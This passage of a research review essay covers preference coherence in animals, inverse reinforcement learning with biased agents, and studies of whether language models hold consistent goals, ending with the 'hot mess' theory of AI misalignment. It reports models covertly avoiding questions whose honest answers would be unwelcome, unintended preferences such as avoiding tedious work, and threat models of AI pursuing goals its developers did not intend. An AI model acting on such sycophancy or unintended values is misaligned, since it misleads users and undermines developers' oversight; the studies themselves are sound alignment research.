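| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 seconds | 3.8 |
| Meagre decoy | 1 | 4 seconds | 0.9 |

Because of the long breaks, the slow decoy gave about four times as much food per minute as the meagre one, so birds trained with the slow decoy ate more.

In one experiment without decoys, ten birds chose between the large and small rewards and received free food that matched what one decoy or the other would have given them. They preferred the large reward in both conditions, but more strongly when they had received less free food (p = 0.008).

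Another twelve birds trained with each decoy in turn. Six of them ate different amounts depending on the decoy. These birds chose the small reward more often when the slow decoy was also available than when they had trained with the meagre decoy and chose between the two main options alone. This looks like a violation of regularity, because an extra option seemed to make an existing one more popular. The other six birds got extra food so that they ate the same amount whichever decoy they trained with, and they showed no significant violation. In both groups, adding a decoy had no significant effect when the training stayed the same.

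The groups were small, and the apparent violation was barely significant (p = 0.049), so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the decoys themselves. But the birds that never saw a decoy show that a difference in food is enough to shift the preference. The same problem may affect an earlier study of grey jays, which were more willing to take a risk for a larger reward after a series of poor choices. Those jays had collected about 25 raisins each, compared with about 62 in the comparison group. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animals.

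In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the value of food changed and the planner stayed the same. The researchers could tell these apart because they controlled how much the birds ate. They also had to make the normative, though hardly controversial, assumption that food is worth more to a hungry bird.

### Modelling the irrationality

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, which requires an assumption about the planner. Many methods assume Boltzmann rationality, which is the exponential choice formula with equal default probabilities. Under this formula, if the woman has a doughnut on two days out of three, its utility exceeds the salad's by (ln 2)/β. This implies that she prefers doughnuts, however random her choices are.

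This works if her mistakes are random, but temptation causes mistakes in one direction. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward at delay d by 1 + kd. Suppose k = 1, a vegetarian café is worth 12, and a doughnut shop on the way there is worth 6. The shop is three blocks away and the café five. At the start, the café is worth 12/6 = 2 and the shop 6/4 = 1.5, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the shop, the café is still two blocks away and worth 12/3 = 4, while the doughnut is worth 6, so she goes in.

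Evans and colleagues call an agent naive if it doesn't foresee this change, and sophisticated if it does. If a six-block route avoids the shop, a sophisticated agent will take it, since 12/7 is about 1.7. The detour is a useful clue because someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have no reason to make it.

One program calculates how probable many possible agents are given the observed behaviour, varying their utilities, discount rates, beliefs and randomness. In one test, an agent made three journeys, eating doughnuts on two and reaching a café by a detour on the other. The program gave a probability of 59% that the agent preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the detour to randomness. Of 50 people who saw the same journeys, 54% thought the agent preferred the café.

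That is weak support, since 54% of 50 people is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The program's 59% also depended on the probability it assigned in advance to very random behaviour. Agreement with human judges shows only that the program shares their assumptions. When Evans and colleagues didn't tell people what the agent knew, explanations based on ignorance also became common, such as the agent not knowing that a closer doughnut shop was open.

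An observer who knows how an agent discounts the future may still be unable to infer its goals. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes someone who can join a gym (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). If she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would go home. If she foresees this, she never joins, and behaves exactly like someone who doesn't care about fitness. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment where episodes have a limited length, even unlimited data about such an agent leaves several reward functions possible. These can lead to different advice if an adviser weighs the future differently from the agent.

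### Learning the bias from data

A program could try to learn an agent's bias instead of assuming one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated agents that searched small grids for rewards. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or hyperbolic discounters. Each kind also had a version that made random mistakes. The program used a neural network to model the agent's planning, and assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar environments.

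This assumption alone can't rule out the reversed reward, so Shah and colleagues added one of two others. In one method, the program first learned the planner from 7,000 tasks in which it knew the agent's reward. In the other, it had no such tasks, but started with a model of an optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would get by pursuing the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum:

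| Real agent | Assume it is optimal | Assume Boltzmann choice | Learn from known rewards | Learn, starting from optimal | Learn with neither assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 | 3 |
| Boltzmann | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 3 |
| Naive discounter with random mistakes | 53 | 77 | 99 | 76 | 3 |
| Average of all 12 agents | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 | 3 |

The last column supports Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. With neither assumption, the program learned almost nothing useful about the agents' goals, yet it predicted their actions in new grids better than the other methods. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the method that started from an optimal planner. Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that an observer has understood what an agent wants.

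Learning the bias also had a disadvantage, because the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm. An exact planner that assumed optimality scored 98% for the optimal agent and 96% for the naive discounter without random mistakes, but only 9% for the Boltzmann agent. In these grids, ignoring a systematic bias did little harm as long as the agent still reached the best square, but ignoring random mistakes greatly reduced the score. Real people may be harder to understand, since they probably have different biases in different tasks.

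An agent's bias can even make its goals easier to infer, if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent near a dangerous hole, with two rewards within reach. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward it values more, but an optimistic one takes the risk and heads straight for the reward it prefers, so the observer can tell which one that is.

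Uncertainty can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. For example, a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20% behaves as if missing a case were four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. The paper proves that an observer can sometimes identify such a trade-off exactly, even if the decision-maker isn't optimal. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the method assumes that the doctor is trying to avoid both kinds of mistake.

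### When the assumed bias is wrong

Some wrong assumptions are harmless. If the observer thinks a Boltzmann agent is twice as random as it is, she will infer rewards that are twice as large but in the same order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a wrong noise level as a rescaling of the reward. It shows that the demonstrator's shortfall, by the observer's standard, has an upper bound proportional to the square of the relative error, so the bound is 25 times as large for an error of 50% as for an error of 10%.

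A wrong discount rate can be much worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that however small the error, the observer may infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose she assumes that the woman values tomorrow's rewards at 0.9 of today's. One hypothesis is that entering the salad bar gives the woman 900 units of pleasure today and 1,000 units of pain tomorrow. At that rate the two cancel out, because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so this hypothesis predicts the same choices as one without them, and no amount of data can exclude it. But if the true figure is 0.91, the combination is worth 900 − 910 = −10, which outweighs the pleasure of an ordinary lunch.

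Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for an observer who is slightly wrong about the effects of the agent's actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already found that none of the standard models is robust to either kind of error. Boltzmann choice is robust to many other errors, but assuming perfect optimality leaves no room for any.

These theorems concern the worst case over all reward functions, including ones with huge positive and negative rewards that almost cancel out. Only seven squares had rewards in Shah and colleagues' grids, which may be one reason a wrong assumption about discounting did so little harm there. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of the problem, but the observer then has to be sure that the restriction hasn't excluded the true one.

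Recent methods still need assumptions of this kind. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to infer rewards from behaviour, however poor the behaviour is. The training examples must be labelled with the correct rewards, so someone must already know what the agents in them wanted. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that an observer can identify the reward exactly if she knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. An observer who knew that doing nothing was always worth zero to the woman could rule out the 1,000 units of pain, because doing nothing tomorrow could not then hurt.

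That condition determines the agent's reward only if the observer has the right model of how the agent chooses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that with the wrong model, the calculation still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the agent's. Getting a well-defined function is therefore not evidence that the model is right.

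## Do language models become more consistent as they become more capable?

Researchers have also fitted utility functions to language models' choices, and here too a well-defined function doesn't prove that the model has the goals it describes. In the best-known attempt, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, using 510 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They then gave each outcome's utility a mean and a standard deviation, choosing the values that best predicted the answers. For example, if two outcomes have mean utilities of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, the model should pick the first about 76% of the time.

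Mazeika and colleagues concluded that more capable models have more coherent preferences. They also found preferences that developers hadn't intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. If capability does bring coherence, training produces consistent preferences without rewarding them directly, much as the selection argument predicts. But the models were asked about outcomes from a fixed list, and their answers had no consequences.

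### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and carry out the ones they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 12 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which score 57. In each trial, a model read two options, wrote "A" or "B" on the first line, and then started on the option it had named. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

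In one experiment, models chose between questions in the style of the website Quora. Wang and colleagues took 200 questions from ten categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgement, and sorted them into 20 sets with one question from each category. Each model chose between every pair within a set. A set of ten contains 120 trios, so each model had 2,400 trios to check for cycles. As with the fruit flies, random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of them.

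More capable models produced cycles less often (correlation r = −0.67). They also had stronger preferences between questions (r = 0.51).

Some of this trend comes from position bias, a tendency to pick whichever option comes first, or second. If a model always picks the first option and is shown A before B, B before C, and C before A, its choices form a cycle even if it has no preference among the three. In an experiment with professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 257 to 1 when two tasks were otherwise equally attractive.

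When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest position bias on the Quora questions, the correlation was weaker, at −0.60 (p = 0.02). The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer significant (p = 0.13). For the professional tasks, taken from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, the correlation was only −0.25 without the seven most biased models (p = 0.42). That doesn't rule out a trend, because with 13 models only a correlation stronger than about 0.55 would be significant.

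Wang and colleagues consider the full figures more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from conflicting values. They are right if the question is whether a dealer could exploit the model. But the cause matters for the claim that coherent values emerge with capability, because a model that lost its position bias would produce fewer cycles even if its ranking of the questions stayed the same.

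### Preferences that nobody seems to have trained

Wang and colleagues call some of the preferences they found "emergent" because training objectives don't obviously explain them. One is an aversion to tedium. They offered models a choice between two versions of the same job, one with twice as many items as the other. Some jobs were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. When tedious and creative jobs had the same length of output, most models picked the shorter version more often for the tedious ones.

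The kind of job mattered, so the models weren't simply preferring to write less. The difference between kinds of job grew with capability among the nine models that always reason before answering (r = 0.83). The trend was weaker and not significant among the nine that don't (r = 0.58, p = 0.10). Developers have little reason to encourage this aversion to tedious work, since many customers want to automate it.

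Models also preferred what Wang and colleagues call leisure. The researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had another model write Quora-style questions that would prompt similar texts. An essay on fungi, for example, became a casual question about why scientists were only now discovering so much about them. Twenty such questions made up the tenth category in the Quora experiment, and nearly every model preferred them to all nine categories of questions from real people.

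The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions were rated 310 Elo points lower, so a model would choose one over an otherwise identical question only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the subject instead of flattering the user. The models also tended to avoid work in real estate and retail.

The evidence that these preferences are emergent is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Wang and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't tell which preferences come from pretraining and which from later training. Several have plausible sources in one or the other. People complain about tedious work, and a model trained to predict their writing may imitate them. People tend to dislike unwelcome answers, and Wang and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have pushed sycophancy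 into this less visible form. The leisure questions came from texts that models write when left alone, so models may favour them because the answers are the easiest to produce.

Training may also have been unable to remove these preferences. It usually gives a model one task at a time and scores the result, so preferring to write metaphors rather than sort words doesn't lower a model's score as long as it sorts words well when told to.

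### Small changes to the options

A model that ranks a fixed list of outcomes consistently may not stay consistent when new ones are added. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by making outcomes slightly better or worse. By transitivity, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions from worst to best, with the original in the middle. One language model wrote the versions, people revised the unclear ones, and a second model checked that the order made sense. Each tested model then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed outcomes 20 times, with the order of the options reversed in half the trials. This gave 3,000 sequences of seven win rates per model, one for each pairing of a ladder with a fixed outcome. A sequence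 passed if the win rate never fell as the versions got better.

On average, 59.5% of sequences passed. Yet when models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They could evidently tell which version was better, but their choices didn't reliably reflect this when they compared each version with other outcomes.

Larger models did not do consistently better:

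| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored lowest, at 10.1%. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

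The test is so strict that a single choice can make a sequence fail. If the seven versions win 2, 5, 8, 13, 12, 16 and 18 of their 20 comparisons with the fixed outcome, the sequence fails because the fifth version wins one fewer than the fourth, even though the model usually prefers both to the fixed outcome. Ajayi and colleagues report that models mostly chose decisively, with win rates near 0 or 1, so many of the failures were probably larger than this.

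The test is also lenient in one respect, because a sequence passes if every version wins all 20 comparisons. That result can be reasonable, since no improvement to a kayak has to outweigh a human life, but a model that ignored the improvements would pass too. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose average win rates hardly changed between the worst versions and the best. With reasoning, only 58.0% of its sequences showed a statistically significant upward trend, compared with 77.2% across all models.

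Most models therefore responded to improvements in the right direction overall, but not at every step. A utility function with random variation could predict many of their choices and still mispredict how they respond when an option gets slightly better.

### Testing the axioms with portfolios

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) used options that are much easier to compare. Each was an investment portfolio described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. A model might have to choose between a 5% expected return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% expected return with a standard deviation of 20%. The twelve models answered with a single letter and couldn't reason first.

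Every model always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. The models' choices were also highly transitive. When a model's first two choices implied a third, Buchanan and Foster found that every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku made that third choice between 95.7% and 100% of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 85.7% of the time.

These figures exclude position bias, because Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The bias could be so extreme that GPT-4o put more than 99% of its probability on one of the two letters when both options were the same portfolio.

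The models did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the first two, and measured how much the odds between those two changed. If the odds change by a factor of r, in either direction, the score is

2 / (1 + r),

which is 1 if nothing changes and 0.5 if the odds triple. The average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, equivalent to a factor of about 15, to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent to about 1.17.

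This is a stricter standard than the one the hummingbirds violated when their favourite flower changed. A model that picks A over B 99% of the time would still pick A 87% of the time if the odds fell by a factor of 15. Buchanan and Foster found that the order of a model's preferences was fairly stable but the strength of those preferences was not, so the third portfolio could change the model's choice only when the first two were nearly equal in value.

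The scores also seem to get worse with size. They fall from 0.920 to 0.763 between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, from 0.644 to 0.322 between the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3, and from 0.586 to 0.301 between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. But the formula gives lower scores to models that respond strongly to everything. Buchanan and Foster estimated that one extra unit of utility, worth roughly one percentage point of return, changes the logarithm of the odds by 1.482 for Gemma 4 and only 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B.

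We can use these estimates to express the disturbance as an equivalent change in return. For Gemma 4, a factor of 15 changes the log odds by about 2.7, as much as 1.8 points of return would. For Llama 3.1 8B, a factor of 1.17 is equivalent to about 4.1 points. By this rough conversion, the third portfolio disturbed Llama 3.1 8B, which had the best score, more than twice as much as Gemma 4, which had the worst. The larger Llama now does better than the smaller one, and the two Qwen models are almost level, though GPT-4o still does worse than GPT-4o Mini. These results don't show that larger models are less consistent, or that they are much more consistent.

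### Working for a preferred outcome

Someone who wants an outcome should be willing to work for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether this is true of seven language models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The outcomes included government policies and numbers of lives saved among people of a particular religion or nationality, or animals of a particular species. The utilities had a mean accuracy of 0.944 in predicting choices that were not used to fit them.

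They then told the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, or translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's text won. Each model wrote one text for an outcome it ranked high and one for an outcome it ranked low. Three language models that were not shown the outcomes judged which text was better.

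The text written for the preferred prize won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The preferred prize did not produce reliably better work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A larger difference in utility between the two prizes did not raise the win rate, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than a competition with no stated prize.

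The models could have written better. When Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction to make a strong effort, the new text won 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model a "world-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%. This matters because an agent that always did its best would write equally well for every prize, however much it cared about each one.

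This may be because the models didn't treat the sponsor as real, or because training had taught them to write equally well whatever the purpose. They didn't ignore the prizes entirely, since texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against texts written for no stated cause. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the poorer writing may reflect learned reluctance rather than a weighing of outcomes.

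The experiment didn't include the latest frontier models, and it covered only writing. Still, it is good evidence that a utility function can predict a model's choices between outcomes very well without predicting how hard the model will work for them.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

A model's probabilities can be inconsistent even if its preferences are not. Pretraining alone can cause this, because even a perfect text predictor may give different answers in different styles. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the inconsistency by calculating how much money a trader could make from it.

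The researchers showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. Each model gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation. The researchers then treated the probabilities as prices and calculated the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit, with a limit of one share traded in total. This calculation doesn't require knowing the stock's actual return.

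In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall in a range just below zero, and 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range up. The ranges don't overlap, so the probability of falling in either should have been 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167. A trader can buy a third of a share in each narrow range for a total of (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 and sell a third of a share in the combined range for 0.8167/3, which leaves him about 0.011. He keeps this whatever the return is, because if it falls in the combined range, one of his purchases pays exactly what he owes, and if it doesn't, nobody owes anything.

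The profit also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. In this example, raising the first two probabilities by about 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount would make them coherent, and smaller changes would not be enough.

Across 100 combinations of stock and date, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral's figure is very large. A bettor could make a guaranteed profit of about the same size against a weather forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain and a 70% chance of no rain for the same day.

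The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

Some of this correlation is built into the measures, because correcting incoherent forecasts can improve their accuracy whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and a dry day a 70% chance. Whether or not it rains, one error is 0.3 and the other is 0.7, so her Brier score (the mean squared error, where lower is better) is 0.29. If she gave each a 50% chance, she would score 0.25 in either case, without learning anything about the weather.

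Accuracy on these questions also differs from general capability. The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which Wang and colleagues list with an intelligence score of only 24. The other models compared included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking could differ for other subjects, since Andrews and Sarkar compared the models only on stock returns.

Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions were more closely connected. Asking about two stocks together, or about several days, increased the profit a trader could make from its answers, partly because extra questions can add trading opportunities but never remove them. But Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets with the same number of questions, and the profit was still higher when more of the answers had to be consistent with one another.

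Irrelevant remarks could have a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added notes to the prompt, saying for example that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and the worst increased the profit about tenfold. One of the most damaging was a user's guess that the probability was around 70%. A guess like this could make forecasts incoherent if it appears with every question. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event 40% and its opposite 60%, but moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 43% and 61%, which add up to 104% and allow a profit of 0.02.

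Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the profit almost to zero. The model can therefore produce coherent forecasts when the related questions appear together. Random variation explains little of the inconsistency between separate conversations, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also distinguish between separate and shared conversations. They ask about groups of related future events, such as a film's possible review scores, and check whether the answers follow three rules. Two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 1, and a broader event must be at least as likely as a narrower one it includes. A model would violate the last rule if it gave a score of at least 95% a higher probability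 than a score of at least 90%.

Filbry and colleagues also tested how models revise their probabilities when given new evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two kinds of protein are equally likely, and a test comes out positive for 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second. After a positive result, the first kind has a probability of 80%. Models generally broke this rule, but did far better when they could reason and run code. The study included models from different years, and modern reasoning models could reproduce the correct probabilities exactly in problems with a known solution.

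### Why the studies disagree

The clearest sign that models become more consistent as they become more capable is that they form fewer cycles on fixed lists, and the studies that don't find the same trend tested harder kinds of consistency. Suppose the wording or order of a question can change any option's apparent utility by up to 2 units. A model will never form a cycle among options worth 0, 10 and 20, but it may do so among options worth 0, 1 and 2. A list that includes both kayaks and global poverty has many large gaps in utility, while neighbouring versions on a ladder have similar utilities. A model can therefore have few cycles on the list and still fail many of the ladder tests, though it would lose little by its own standards from most of these failures.

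Comparing two versions of one outcome is also easier than comparing either with a different kind of outcome. The versions differ in one respect, so the model only has to identify the better one. Comparing different kinds of outcome requires weighing one value against another, and the weights may vary with the wording. This would explain how models could be right 97.3% of the time within a ladder but much less consistent outside it.

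Wang and colleagues found strong preferences, while Zhou and Ackerman found that preferences had no effect on effort. These results are compatible. In Wang and colleagues' study, the model's choice determined what it wrote next. In Zhou and Ackerman's, the prize was something that would supposedly happen in the world after the conversation ended. A model could prefer explaining concepts to giving relationship advice without caring about anything beyond its own text.

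GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts are almost perfectly coherent within a conversation when it answers all the questions together, but they are less coherent across conversations. A trader could exploit this by opening several conversations at once. How coherent the agent is therefore depends on whether we count each conversation as a separate agent or treat the network that produces them all as one. A company that runs thousands of copies of a model has to worry about coherence between copies, even if each copy is consistent on its own.

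These differences affect what the tests can show about a model's goals. A low rate of cycles shows that one ranking can summarise the model's choices from a particular list, but a table of fixed answers could produce the same result. The ladders are a better test of whether a model has a goal, because an agent that cares about an outcome should respond when the outcome improves. Wang and colleagues' experiments can predict which jobs a model will pick if a user lets it choose, but not whether it would do anything to get that choice. Zhou and Ackerman's test comes closest to testing the worry behind *Utility Engineering*, that a model might act on values its developers didn't intend, and the models in their experiments did not do so.

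The portfolio experiments measure only the trade-off between risk and return. All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to show the attitudes to risk they specified, and its choices closely matched those targets. A model can therefore have a consistent attitude to risk because someone trained it to have that attitude.

Testing a model's forecasts for Dutch books doesn't show what goals it has, because a coherent forecaster could have any goal or none. But incoherent forecasts would make an agent worse at pursuing most goals. If a forecaster gave a 70% chance of too much rain and a 70% chance of too little, a farmer who relied on it might pay for both drainage and irrigation when the true odds justified only one.

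## Are the remaining errors random or systematic, and does more reasoning remove them?

Averaging several forecasts reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the forecaster always overestimates the chance of rain. The distinction matters for AI safety because a model that fails differently each time may cause accidents, while one that fails the same way every time may be pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend.

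### The hot-mess conjecture

*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) proposes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Its main example is people, who seem to be the most intelligent animals but often change their goals and undermine themselves. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume instead that a very intelligent system would pursue one goal consistently.

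He tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 entities in total, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five volunteers ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He described coherence as how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behaviour, and how far it avoided undermining itself. None of the volunteers knew his hypothesis. Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this held among living creatures, among organisations and among machine-learning models.

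Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The volunteers largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and he suggests that people may call behaviour incoherent when they don't understand it. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but its plans are harder to guess. His question also combined consistency with having a single aim. Someone who trades off friendship, health and thrift at fixed rates satisfies the axioms, but a volunteer might still rate her less coherent than a thermostat because she has more than one aim.

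Even if the conjecture is true, intelligent systems could still be very effective. Sohl-Dickstein points out that what an entity achieves depends roughly on its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. An entity with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently achieves 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% achieves 30. Jakub makes a related objection in *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, that we should ask how much a system influences its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

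### Error incoherence

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace these opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias and variance. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high has only bias. One that reads three degrees too high half the time and three degrees too low the other half has only variance. Both have a mean squared error of 9. In general,

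error = bias² + variance,

and error incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Error incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance, can rise while a model's behaviour improves. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.10, so its total error is 0.30 and its error incoherence is 0.33. A new model with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.03 has a total error of 0.05 but an error incoherence of 0.60. The new model is more accurate and varies less from one attempt to the next.

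The problem is easiest to see in coding tasks, where Hägele and colleagues score programs by the automated tests they pass. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error incoherence on a single test is therefore p, the pass rate. It is 0 for a model that never passes and 0.9 for one that passes nine times in ten.

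### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. These models were recent at the time of the research, in summer 2025, but all are now well behind the most capable ones. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The models usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

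Error incoherence was higher in groups of tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across all the models and types of task. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question had much higher error incoherence than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar.

This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistent mistakes, because a model may reason longer when it is already struggling with a question. Hägele and colleagues also raised the models' reasoning budgets, the settings that control how much a model may reason. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This is better evidence about cause and effect because the researchers set the budgets themselves, and it suggests that extra reasoning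 makes mistakes slightly more consistent.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but for Llama 3 models error incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest questions.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. However, these networks always made their most likely prediction, so the variance came from starting at different points and not from repeating the same attempt.

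Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. In the new model example, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance from 0.03 to 0.0075 and error incoherence from 0.60 to 0.27. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that variance falls in this way. But averaging is rarely practical for an agent acting in the world, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged.

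They conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

### The dispute over what this measures

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error incoherence isn't what people normally mean by incoherence. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of this model's error is variance, but it makes so few errors that it could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question, however, counts as perfectly coherent. The post also says that in most of the experiments on model size, error incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew.

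The objection is right about the word. The collector's cyclic preferences never change, yet a dealer can exploit them. GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts hardly varied when Andrews and Sarkar repeated their questions, but the forecasts still allowed a Dutch book. Error incoherence would miss nearly all of this inconsistency, because it compares repeated answers to one question, not answers to different questions.

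The researchers accepted some of the criticism. In a reply to the LessWrong post, one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent.

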